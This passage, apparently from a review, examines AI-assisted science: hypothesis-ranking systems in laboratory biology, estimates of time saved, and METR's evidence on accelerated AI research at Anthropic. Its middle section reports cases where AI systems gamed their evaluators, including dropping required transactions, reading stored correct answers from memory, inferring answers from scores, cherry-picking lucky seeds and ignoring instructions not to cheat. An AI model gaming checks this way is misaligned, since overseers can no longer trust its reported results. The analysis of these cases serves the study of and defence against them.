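A more demanding test is whether later research can build on a result. Nam and colleagues tested this on one problem, splitting text into tokens. ScientistTwo improved on the human method by 10.9%. Starting from its own new method, it gained another 9.6%, then another 8.2% in a third cycle. The cycles must run in sequence because each starts from the previous one's finished method, so at two to three days each, the three would take about a week. Nobody arranged such a sequence for the 936 agents, and their chains of studies citing one another were no longer than chance would produce.

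## Systems that propose hypotheses for laboratory science

AI-scientist pipelines test their ideas by running code, but a biologist testing whether a drug prevents scarring in liver tissue must first spend weeks growing the tissue, and can usually test only a few drugs. Language models can propose thousands in that time, so it matters a lot which few are ranked highest.

### How Google's AI co-scientist ranks ideas

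Google introduced its AI co-scientist in February 2025. As Gottweis and Natarajan (2025), in *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist*, explain, a scientist states a research goal in ordinary language and several kinds of agent then work on it, all based on the Gemini model:

```
Generation:   propose hypotheses from the scientific literature
Proximity:    group similar hypotheses, so that the search stays varied
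Reflection:   criticise each hypothesis as a referee would
Ranking:      compare hypotheses in pairs and update their ratings
Evolution:    combine and rewrite the top-rated hypotheses
Meta-review:  pass on lessons from the debates, write the final proposal
```

A supervisor agent divides the work among many agents that run in parallel. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) reports that the system can explore thousands of research directions. Most of the computing goes into checking hypotheses against papers and databases.

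The loop is much like that of an evolutionary coding agent, except that the evaluator is a debate between language models. The ratings use the Elo system from chess. In its usual form, a hypothesis with rating $R_A$ should beat one with rating $R_B$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Beating a stronger opponent raises a rating by more than beating a weak one.

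A high rating means that a hypothesis wins arguments judged by a language model, which doesn't show that it is true. Google tested the ratings on difficult science questions with known answers, and higher-rated answers were more often correct. On 15 open research goals chosen by seven experts, the ratings kept rising as the system spent more time, but the system produced those ratings itself. For 11 of the goals, experts preferred the co-scientist's results to those of other models, but the sample was small and nobody had tested the proposals.

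### Five drug targets for liver fibrosis

The best-documented laboratory test comes from Gary Peltz's group at Stanford University, which worked with Google on liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked the co-scientist how epigenomic changes, which alter gene activity without altering the DNA sequence, contribute to the disease. It proposed blocking three kinds of protein and recommended ways to measure the effects. For comparison, Peltz picked two other targets from the literature.

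The researchers tested drugs against all five targets on *organoids*, tiny pieces of liver-like tissue grown from human stem cells.

| Target | Chosen by | Drugs tested | Less scarring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDAC | co-scientist | 1 | yes |
| BRD4 | co-scientist | 3 | yes, with all three |
| DNMT1 | co-scientist | 1 | no, and the drug was toxic |
| EZH2 | Peltz | 1 | no |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | 1 | no |

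Two out of three looks much better than none out of two, but with so few targets the difference could easily be luck. If two of the five targets work, a random split into groups of three and two puts both in the group of three 30% of the time. Google's announcement had also been more positive than the paper, describing all the treatments the co-scientist suggested as promising.

People contributed a good deal both before and after the system ran. Peltz told Dolan (2025), in *Google’s AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, that the team used a single, carefully prepared prompt, which named the area to look at and the organoid method. So the prompt narrowed the search space, and the laboratory already had a working test. According to *AI Co-Scientist, an agent that generates research hypotheses, aiding drug discovery*, experts also picked the three targets from 15 highly ranked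 proposals. In a similar project on leukaemia, experts chose five drugs from the top 30, and three of the five killed leukaemia cells. These success rates are therefore partly due to the experts.

Vorinostat, the HDAC drug, is approved as a cancer treatment, which would make it easier to try in patients. The idea of using it against liver fibrosis wasn't entirely new, since Guan and colleagues cite earlier work in which it reduced fibrosis in rodents, but Peltz found only two papers that had directly tested it against the disease. The co-scientist had found a neglected lead, which is useful in a field with some 180,000 papers.

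This result is still a long way from a treatment. The researchers added each drug at the same time as the substance that causes scarring, so they tested whether the drugs prevent scars, not whether they remove existing ones. The organoids also lack immune cells, which matter in many liver diseases. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that such results support only the claim that the system, with expert guidance, produced candidates that worked in laboratory cells.

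### Ten years or two days

A second case got far more attention. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London study cf-PICIs, small genetic elements that spread between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. These elements pack their DNA into a shell but have no tail with which to inject it into a new host. The team found through experiments that cf-PICIs take tails from viruses that infect other species, which explains how the same elements turn up in so many kinds of bacteria. Before publishing this, Penadés asked the co-scientist the same question. It reached the same conclusion in 48 hours, compared with about a decade for the team, according to the BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years*.

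However, a reader's comment under Slashdot's *Google's AI 'Co-Scientist' Solved a 10-Year Superbug Problem in Two Days* (2025) quotes New Scientist as reporting that the system had been given the team's own 2023 paper, which says that these elements steal tails. The researchers thought then that the theft was more limited, and the remaining step was to see that the tails could come from viruses of quite different bacteria. Accounts differ on what else the system was given. Dolan writes that the researchers supplied only public information from before the discovery, while Levey, in *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, says that its sources included privately submitted documents.

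The team's decade of work also isn't directly comparable to the co-scientist's two days, because the decade included proving the answer in the laboratory, while the co-scientist only proposed it. The system gave five ranked hypotheses, with the correct one first. If only one was right, a random ordering would put it first one time in five, so the ranking is less impressive than the answer being on the list at all. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, chose a question they had already answered because validating a new AI hypothesis can take decades. The system might have spared them some wrong turns if they'd had it ten years earlier, but nobody has estimated how many years those took.

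### Robin and Kosmos

The research nonprofit FutureHouse built Robin to analyse results as well as propose hypotheses. In *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) used it to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Its literature agents suggested helping certain retinal cells clear away debris. According to *Put the Lab in the Loop*, Robin then found 30 candidate drugs, wrote a report on each and ranked the reports in a tournament.

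Researchers tested ten drugs, and Robin's data-analysis agent found that one of them, Y-27632, had the desired effect. Robin then proposed two follow-up experiments. One measured gene activity and pointed to a protein that pumps fats out of the cells. The other tested a second set of drugs, and the best performer was ripasudil, which doctors already use for glaucoma. Both follow-ups depended on the first results, so the project needed at least two rounds of experiments, one after the other, no matter how many agents read papers in parallel.

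FutureHouse describes the intellectual framework as entirely AI-driven, but *Put the Lab in the Loop* describes a somewhat larger human role. People reviewed the list of drugs and told Robin what type of analysis to run.

The project took two and a half months, from the idea of building Robin to the submission of the paper. FutureHouse doesn't divide that time into stages. ITIF's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2026) gives the only comparison for a single stage, reporting that Robin analysed 551 papers in about 30 minutes, compared with an estimated 540 hours by hand. That estimate allows almost an hour per paper and adds up to 13 or 14 weeks of full-time work for one person, longer than the entire project took. A small team in a hurry would surely have read fewer papers, which means much of the 540 hours is work that nobody would have done.

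Edison Scientific, a spinoff of FutureHouse, released Kosmos in November 2025. Kosmos starts from a dataset and a broad goal, and runs literature and data-analysis agents in parallel for up to 12 hours. The agents share findings in a common record, and each cycle builds on the earlier ones. An average run reads about 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. Edison reported that independent scientists judged 79.4% of the statements in Kosmos's reports to be accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% for those from the literature. It was only 57.9% for statements that combined evidence into an interpretation, the kind a laboratory would most want to act on.

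Edison's collaborators estimated that a run of 20 cycles did work that would have taken them about six months. Edison calculated about four months, assuming 15 minutes per paper and two hours per data analysis. The estimate for Robin assumed an hour per paper, and at that rate the reading alone would take more than eight months. Estimates of human time saved therefore vary widely with their assumptions, and none of these comes from timing people on the same task. OpenScientist, which *Nature Medicine* published in November 2026, presents five case studies rated by experts, too few to show how often such a system is right.

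Running many agents in parallel can save a lot of time when the data already exist. Nearly 2,000 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind analysed the effects of disrupting 1,947 genes in mouse brains in 32 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026). If every agent was busy throughout, one agent would have needed about six weeks. But scientists had to do the gene experiments first, and the agents' proposed explanations still need laboratory tests.

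### A worked timeline

The liver study allows a rough estimate of how much time AI could save. Guan and colleagues put the cells into small wells on day 10, added the drugs on day 13 and measured scarring in cells given the AI-suggested drugs until day 25. They don't report how long it took to choose the targets or analyse the results, so the table is an illustration that uses assumed figures for those two stages. The two days for choosing targets with AI come from the bacterial case.

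| Stage | Days without AI | Days with AI | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose targets | 14 | 2 | assumed |
| Grow organoids | 13 | 13 | Guan and colleagues |
| Treat and measure them | 12 | 12 | Guan and colleagues |
| Analyse the results | 10 | 1 | assumed |
| Total | 49 | 28 | |

AI removes 21 days, or 43% of the total. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 25 days, so AI could make it at most about twice as fast.

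The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If one person would have had to read for 540 hours without AI, choosing targets would have taken about 95 days, and AI would make the project 4.6 times as fast. But the researchers measured these drugs in at least three separately prepared batches, and if a laboratory had to grow three batches one after another, AI would cut the total only from 99 days to 78. A second round that depends on the first also reduces the speedup, because it repeats the experiment but not the initial reading. Two rounds would take 84 days without AI and 54 with it, a saving of 36%.

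Real projects also include work that the table omits. Google announced the liver results in February 2025, and the paper appeared seven months later.

### Fewer tests or faster ones

Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts biomedicine with mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate takes almost no time or money. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and only partly answers the question, so an AI system has to learn from sparse, late and noisy results. More proposals don't help much if the laboratory already has a long queue of tests.

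The natural reply is that a system with good judgment needs fewer tests. Tiago Dias da Costa, who worked with Penadés, told Levey that much of discovery consists of exploring dead ends, and that an AI able to rule them out could allow progress at an extraordinary pace. This could matter more than faster reading. Suppose a round takes 25 days, a laboratory can run one round at a time, and it stops at the first drug that works:

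| Share of tested drugs that work | Drugs per round | Average rounds | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 4.4 | 111 days |
| 25% | 5 | 1.3 | 33 days |
| 5% | 20 | 1.6 | 39 days |
| 25% | 20 | 1.0 | 25 days |

With five drugs per round, a ranking that raises the success rate from 5% to 25% saves 78 days, far more than the 21 days saved by faster thinking in the earlier timeline. But a laboratory that can test 20 drugs at once gets most of that benefit without any ranking, and better ranking then saves only another two weeks. That capacity is plausible for organoids, since Guan and colleagues' platform compared 25 drugs. Ranking should matter most for tests that are hard to run in parallel, such as animal studies and clinical trials.

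It is unknown whether the systems rank that well, because laboratories in the leukaemia, liver and Robin projects tested only proposals from near the top of the list. They would also have to test some from the bottom to measure what the ranking adds, but it is hard to justify spending a laboratory's budget on those. The tasks were also fairly simple. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes the hypotheses as largely straightforward, such as that one drug will work for one disease.

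Robots could reduce the work of running the tests. *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (Riddle, 2026) reports on laboratories where machines take over the most laborious tasks, and *Swedish researchers create an 'AI scientist'* (Euronews, 2026) describes a system that runs its own experiments. This would let a laboratory test more drugs per round and waste less time between rounds, but it wouldn't speed up the growth of stem cells into liver tissue, which took more than half of the 25 days.

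A test also doesn't become more informative because it is faster or better chosen. Guan and colleagues note that many drugs for liver fibrosis looked promising in preclinical studies but proved unsafe or ineffective in clinical trials. A system that learns from organoids may get very good at predicting how organoids respond, but researchers still have to test Vorinostat in patients and wait for the results to find out whether it helps them.

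## Case reports of searches that exploited their evaluator

A search raises the score its evaluator returns, even when that score no longer measures what people wanted. If the evaluator passes even a small share of bad candidates, extra attempts eventually stop helping, as the formula for imperfect evaluators shows. Reports from 2025 and 2026 describe searches that exploited four kinds of evaluator flaw: a missing requirement, correct answers that programs could access, random noise in the scores, and a tolerance for rounding errors.

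### A scheduler that skipped 99 of 100 transactions

Oved and colleagues came across a clear example while comparing many short runs with fewer long ones. One of their tasks was to put database transactions in an order that finishes them all as early as possible. The evaluator gives each program three workloads of 100 transactions and calculates

$$\text{score} = \frac{10^6}{1 + \text{makespan}}$$

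where the makespan is the time needed to finish everything in the schedule. Before scoring, it checks only that the schedule is a reordering of the transactions it contains. It doesn't check that all 100 are there, so a program can finish sooner by leaving some out.

| System | Best score in 40 runs | Makespan | Transactions scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,386 | 227 | 300 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 200 | about 255 of 300 |
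| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 46 | 3 of 300 |

AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction from each workload and skipped the other 99, which gave it about four times the best earlier score. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs did this. If each run has a 5% chance of finding this gap in the evaluator, the chance that at least one run finds it is 14% with three runs and 87% with 40. The 5% estimate rests on only two cases, though, and the true chance per run could be anywhere from under 1% to about 17%.

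The two exploiting runs also raise AdaEvolve's average. AdaEvolve averages 4,766 per run, ahead of EvoX (4,255) and OpenEvolve (4,229). But if both exploiting runs scored about 21,000, its other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, the lowest of the three systems.

OpenEvolve's program dropped about 45 transactions from one workload and completed the other two, so it scored 13% above EvoX. This is more worrying in one way than a fourfold jump, because people are less likely to suspect a gain that looks like ordinary progress.

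Oved and colleagues had already rescored each run's best program, because the evaluator generates a random workload every time. Rescoring removes luck, but a program that schedules only one transaction will do well on any workload. The right fix is to count the scheduled transactions, which takes one more line of code and almost no running time. Oved and colleagues kept the official evaluator so that their scores would be comparable with earlier ones. A new search would be needed to find out how well OpenEvolve and AdaEvolve can schedule the full workload, because programs that drop transactions may have influenced many of the programs that came later.

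Beck and colleagues also saw reward hacking on the problem of sums and differences of sets. They added checks on the type and size of the numbers, including one that rejects integers too large for the evaluator to handle safely. Generating programs took longer than testing them, so the stricter checks probably added little to running time.

A requirement can also be missing because the tests are too narrow. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Luu describes an agent that spent a month writing a program to search text for patterns, with instructions not to tailor it to the benchmark. The result was 1.4 times faster than a leading program on that benchmark, but 10 times slower on some cases from a second benchmark that Luu had held back. Running the second benchmark takes far less time than the search did, but it exposed the problem only after the month had been spent.

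### Correct answers within reach

On 20 February 2025 Sakana AI announced a system that evolves kernels for graphics processors. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported that the system matched or beat PyTorch, a standard AI software library, on 186 of 250 operations. The median speed-up on those operations was 1.52 times, and a few ran at least 50 times faster.

Outsiders could not confirm the speed-ups that Sakana AI claimed for its AI CUDA Engineer. By 24 February the company had acknowledged that the system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the check for correctness, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, which maintains the benchmark Sakana AI had used, lists a common trick of this type, in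 which the kernel calculates nothing and the evaluator reads its output from memory that still holds the correct answer.

Seven months later the company published a stricter benchmark. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, ran a newer version of the system on 200 of the old tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13. After they excluded the tasks with loopholes, the average was 1.49. Some of the fake speed-ups had been between 50 and 120, and just three kernels that appear 110 times faster would raise an average of 1.49 over 200 tasks to about 3.1.

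The new benchmark tests each kernel from several starting states and on several input sizes, and measures its speed in more than one way. The best kernels were up to 2.5 times faster than PyTorch under these tests. Some kernels for simple operations still lost speed on input sizes the search had not used. Compiling a kernel for testing takes at least a minute, so Lange and colleagues had language models screen out likely failures first. The whole search took less than two hours per kernel on four processors. Better tests can therefore fit into a short search, although people had to work out what to test.

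In Anthropic's study of automated alignment researchers, Wen and colleagues removed the correct answers from the agents' workspaces and let the agents submit predictions to a separate scoring service. Some agents still worked out a few of the answers from their scores. Others inferred answers from patterns in the data, or answered coding questions by running the code, so they did not need the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues had not predicted these methods, and when they patched the set-up, the agents found new ones.

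Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely low, around ten in hundreds of hours of work, and a limit that strict also removes most of the feedback the agents need. Test data from different sources didn't reliably expose the shortcuts either, because on the mathematics and coding tasks the same patterns also worked on that data. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the final methods on entirely new datasets. A training run in their study took less than two hours, so such a test adds little time to a five-day search once people have prepared the data.

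### Lucky runs and tiny overlaps

Some of the same agents also exploited noise. They trained a model with many random seeds (the starting numbers that determine the random choices in training), kept the version that happened to score best, and used it to train the next model. Retraining the winning methods with new seeds would reveal most of the gains that came from luck. Ten new runs for each of the top five methods, 50 in total, could finish within two hours if there were enough processors to run them all at once.

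A small tolerance can matter a lot in circle packing. ShinkaEvolve's evaluator accepts overlaps of up to one ten-millionth, so every radius can grow by half that amount, which adds 0.0000013 to the sum of the radii. That gain is over 170 times the 0.0000000075 by which Beck and colleagues beat the best earlier published result.

Two packings posted on the web, from Hyra and a system called Evölther, had even higher reported scores, but both failed when Beck and colleagues allowed no overlap between circles. After Beck's team shrank the circles slightly, Hyra's packing scored below the team's own, and Evölther's still scored higher, but only in the fifteenth decimal place. At that precision, the order in which the computer does the arithmetic can affect whether a packing counts as valid.

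Shrinking the circles takes a fraction of a second. Exact arithmetic would settle the question, because computers store these coordinates as fractions. A program can therefore compare the squared distances without rounding, and there are only 325 pairs. These records also show that a search can benefit from a flaw in its evaluator without appearing to cheat, since numerical optimisers routinely stop at the edge of what it accepts.

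### Instructions and reviewers

Telling the model not to exploit the evaluator is the easiest remedy, but it did not work reliably in two reported cases. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reports a test of such instructions with GPT-5-mini in four set-ups. After the researchers added them, the number of attempts flagged for gaming the test fell in two set-ups and rose in the other two, in one case from 50 to 95. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a model that ignored an added sentence forbidding it to copy a reference model.

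The kernel researchers therefore checked every attempt after the search. They calculated the shortest time the hardware could take to do the work, and rejected any kernel that seemed more than 10% faster than that limit. Most of the kernels that gamed the evaluator were not that fast, so the researchers also had a language model review the code. In one set-up with GPT-5.2, these and other checks rejected 306 of about 2,360 attempts. Without the checks, the average speed-up would have been 5.34x instead of 2.85x.

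Once one attempt had exploited the test, later attempts tended to inherit the exploit. Reviewing each attempt during the search would add a model call per attempt but could prevent many wasted attempts. The stronger models were also flagged more often. Kernels that return a stored answer were common with GPT-5.2 and rare with the weaker models, perhaps because it takes skill to write one that passes the tests. All three models came from one company, so other companies' models may behave differently.

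### Whether evaluators become the bottleneck

Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Their own experience supports this, since the agents kept finding flaws in the evaluator that its builders had missed. Kernel-writing competitions have had the same problem. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues found several exploits that got past the verifier, from tampering with the timer to physically impossible scores. Their defence starts from checks that human experts supplied.

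Repairs can also be slow, because the next flaw may appear only after someone has fixed the last one and rerun the search. If each search takes five days, four repairs would require 20 days of reruns, plus the time people need to notice and fix each flaw. More agents might find several flaws in the same run, but they would not shorten each run.

Many flaws, however, are easy to find and fix. Adding the missing count of transactions takes one line of code, and outsiders exposed the problem with Sakana AI's results within days. A wide search can even help test the evaluator. AdaEvolve reached its top score within 40 of its 200 iterations, so a team could start with many short runs, read the highest-scoring programs, and fix the evaluator before paying for long runs. An impossible score, such as Vesper's on circle packing, makes a flaw easy to spot. Wen and colleagues report that checking the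 agents' ideas took them far less time than coming up with them would have, although they expect checking to get harder.

Formal checking removes noise and rounding errors, and a leaked answer does no harm if the program still has to prove it. Checking can also be quick. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after he released it in November 2026. But formal checking does not detect a requirement that was left out. A formal proof that AdaEvolve's schedule was a reordering of the transactions it contained would have been correct but useless. A proof also can't show that a training method will work on new data.

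The idea that evaluators are the bottleneck therefore fits open-ended machine learning research much better than mathematics, where people can often state the whole requirement in a few lines. Programs such as schedulers fall in between. Blatant exploits there waste little time, but someone has to read the winning program or write a better test to rule out an exploit like OpenEvolve's 13% gain.

### How often it happens

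None of these reports can show how often searches exploit their evaluators. People rarely write about an evaluator that worked, so the published cases could exaggerate the problem. They could also miss most of it if many exploits produce only modest gains, because people can only report the exploits they notice, and absurd scores are the easiest to notice.

Even the studies that give counts are narrow. The rate of two runs in 40 applies to one system on one task, and the rate of 306 attempts in 2,360 applies to one model and set-up on a benchmark with known loopholes. Some of those 306 may only have called PyTorch's existing functions, which gives correct results but breaks the rules of the test. Accounts of "cheating" can also describe a different problem. In Cerebras' *How to stop your autoresearch loop from cheating* (2026), an agent spent much of a 12-hour run on a question it had not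 been asked, but it did not exploit its score. Cerebras responded by giving each experiment a separate directory and checking more often.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measures how often agents exploit their evaluator. Across thousands of runs with three frontier models and five agent configurations, it compares the scores the agents could see with their results on tasks hidden from them. The measured rate is for kernels and algorithms, where people can build hidden tests fairly easily. In most other research, someone would first have to create such tests, and they could have flaws of their own.

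## Evidence on the pace of whole research programmes

A research programme consists of many searches and a lot of other work, so speeding up one search may hardly change the programme's pace. In 2026 METR published two studies of whole programmes. One covers the NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest to train a small language model quickly, and the other covers Anthropic.

### Seventy-seven records on one small model

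Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants in the speedrun set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. METR reviewed the code for each record and classified it by where the main idea came from.

| Origin of the idea | Example | Combined speed-up | Share of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or library | a faster attention library | 6.7 times | 55% |
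| Adapted from existing work | a pattern of connections from image networks | 3.0 times | 32% |
| Invented in the contest | the Muon optimiser | 1.6 times | 14% |

The three speed-ups multiply, so the last column compares their logarithms. More than half of the progress came from applying techniques that already existed elsewhere. The mix changed as people caught up with published research. Only one of the first 20 records relied on an invention, compared with a third of the 57 since January 2025.

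METR also graded how obvious each idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas together produced a 21-fold speed-up, which leaves only about 1.5-fold for the deeper ones. This favours making many low-effort attempts, since a wide search through known techniques could have found most of the gain. But the speed-ups measured in the contest understate the value of the best inventions. For example, developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, have adopted Muon.

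Four of the records credit an AI agent together with a human co-contributor. One agent, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, an error people had missed for months. METR rated all four contributions shallow to moderate, and none was an invention. Four records picked at random from the later period would include no invention about a fifth of the time, so the lack of one here is weak evidence that agents are less original than people. The teams didn't disclose how much computing the agents used, and nobody outside the teams knows how many attempts failed.

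### How many records needed earlier ones

Each record has to beat the previous one, but it doesn't necessarily build on the same idea. METR did not count how many records depended on earlier ones, although its examples include some that probably did. Record 18 lowered a cap on certain numbers in the model from 30 to 15, so somebody must have added the cap first. An agent later sped up a calculation that includes the same kind of cap. By contrast, record 12 gained 30% by switching to FlexAttention, which was newly released software, so it depended on that release rather than on record 11.

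Training time can't explain why the contest took 22 months. Even if all 77 records had been tested one after another, and every test had taken the original 45 minutes, the tests would have taken less than 58 hours in total. Most of the time must have gone into thinking of ideas, writing code, trying things that failed and waiting for outside inventions. Agents can shorten much of that work, and many of them can do it in parallel. But 77 consecutive month-long training runs would take more than six years, so the result does not apply to research that needs large runs at every step.

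### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines a leading company rather than a contest. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts.

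METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of method, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before. That is a broader claim than METR's, because METR is unsure how far these scores reflect ability on real work.

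Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would be the most useful evidence on parallel research. Readers can examine the benchmark trend but must largely trust METR about its causes.

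The published figures cover the whole company, so they don't show how much of the gain came from running many agents at once. Employees' remarks suggest that it helped. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of a critique of the assessment, quotes one researcher who says people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which work. Another says AI allows many more experiments at the same time. A third says only ideas and computing hold them back now, no longer writing code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that agents can now hand hours of work to other agents.

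These are anecdotes about people directing agents, not agents doing research alone. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. One such factor may be the shift to models that reason before answering. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that progress sped up on three of the four measures it examined, apparently because these models improve two to three times as fast as older kinds. If the earlier period in METR's comparison contains many models of the older kind, recent progress would look fast even without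 help from AI.

Computing for experiments is a separate matter from computing for the final training run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

Here $L$ is research labour, human or AI, and $C$ is the computing available for experiments. If AI doubles $L$, a sensible company will want to double $C$ as well, since it has twice as many ideas to test. Progress then doubles, but labour accounts for only 55% of the doubling. Applying that share to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to computing. Without the extra computing, the company would need 3.5 times its original labour to double progress.

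The split depends partly on how the contributions are counted, because without AI the company would have had less use for the extra computing. It also assumes that the cost per unit of computing stays the same however much a company buys. If the price rises steeply with demand, Anthropic will have added less computing, and AI deserves more of the credit. The objection still matters for parallel research, because a company can start another thousand agents in minutes but can't get the chips for their experiments that quickly.

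METR's estimate also implies that researchers themselves have sped up by far more than a factor of two. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve through both better algorithms and larger training runs. If training runs keep growing at the old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace of progress to double. Those figures would follow if algorithms had previously supplied between half and two thirds of progress. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

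Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments follows its past trend, labour must rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so making progress 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra's rough final estimate is 10 times as much. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about 12 times.

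Self-reports are weak evidence, and other approaches give lower numbers. Kwa (2026), also at METR, started from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's contributors merge per day. Assuming the new code is as good and concise as the old, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree. METR's randomised pilot measured a speed-up of 1.8, but it compared two AI models on one task and did not include people working without AI.

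Cotra stresses that a tenfold gain means each researcher does ten days' work per day, which is worth more than ten researchers working at normal speed. The duplication exponent expresses this difference. There is no good direct measurement of it for AI research, so forecasters mostly assume a value. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of how fast AI could take off used 0.7. At that value, about 27 parallel copies of a researcher get as much done as one working ten times as fast.

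### A threshold met on expectations

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. By Cotra's summary, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much, and AI systems doing AI research are a plausible cause.

In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, basing the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that only a day earlier the company had published a document saying that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The statements of 9 and 10 November are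 compatible, since the first concerns a single model and the second the direction of the whole programme.

Cotra read METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the line. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had passed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's announcement is therefore evidence of what its leaders expect, but it adds no new measurement to METR's.

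### The argument that automated researchers would compress progress

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has worked out the most detailed version of this argument. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set it out in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Suppose that AI does all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of software efficiency then allows twice as much research on the same hardware. Whether progress speeds up depends on $r$, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling takes

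$$2^{\,1/r - 1}$$

times as long as the one before. With $r = 1.2$ each takes about 11% less time than the last, and with $r = 0.8$ about 19% more. Eth and Davidson consider it quite plausible that $r$ is above 1.

To achieve this in practice, a large number of automated researchers must be able to tell which results are good, learn about large models from small experiments, get enough computing power, and avoid long waits for one another's results.

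Much of AI research can be scored with a number, such as a training error, a running time or a benchmark score. But someone must decide which number is worth improving, and agents exploit flaws in the evaluators they are given. METR's evidence of acceleration also comes from well-specified tasks. Defenders of the argument can reply that a few people could supply judgement for thousands of agents. If that judgement made up 10% of the original work, Amdahl's law would still allow almost a tenfold speed-up. Poor scoring therefore limits the argument, but defeats it only if judgement turns out to be most of the work.

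Methods that work on small models don't always help large ones. Muon moved successfully from the speedrun to very large models, but one method that Anthropic's agents found on small models brought no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4. METR cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that the biggest gains in efficiency came from innovations that help more as models grow. A search that tests only small models could reject such innovations.

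Researchers can guard against this by testing at several sizes and following the trend. Three runs with a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of a full run's computing would together use 11% as much as the full run, and they can run in parallel. That is practical for a few promising ideas but not for thousands, so agents would still have to choose well from the results of small runs.

**Computing.** Economists describe how well one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, $\sigma$. If labour $L$ and computing $C$ both start at 1 and matter equally, a standard formula for the rate of progress is

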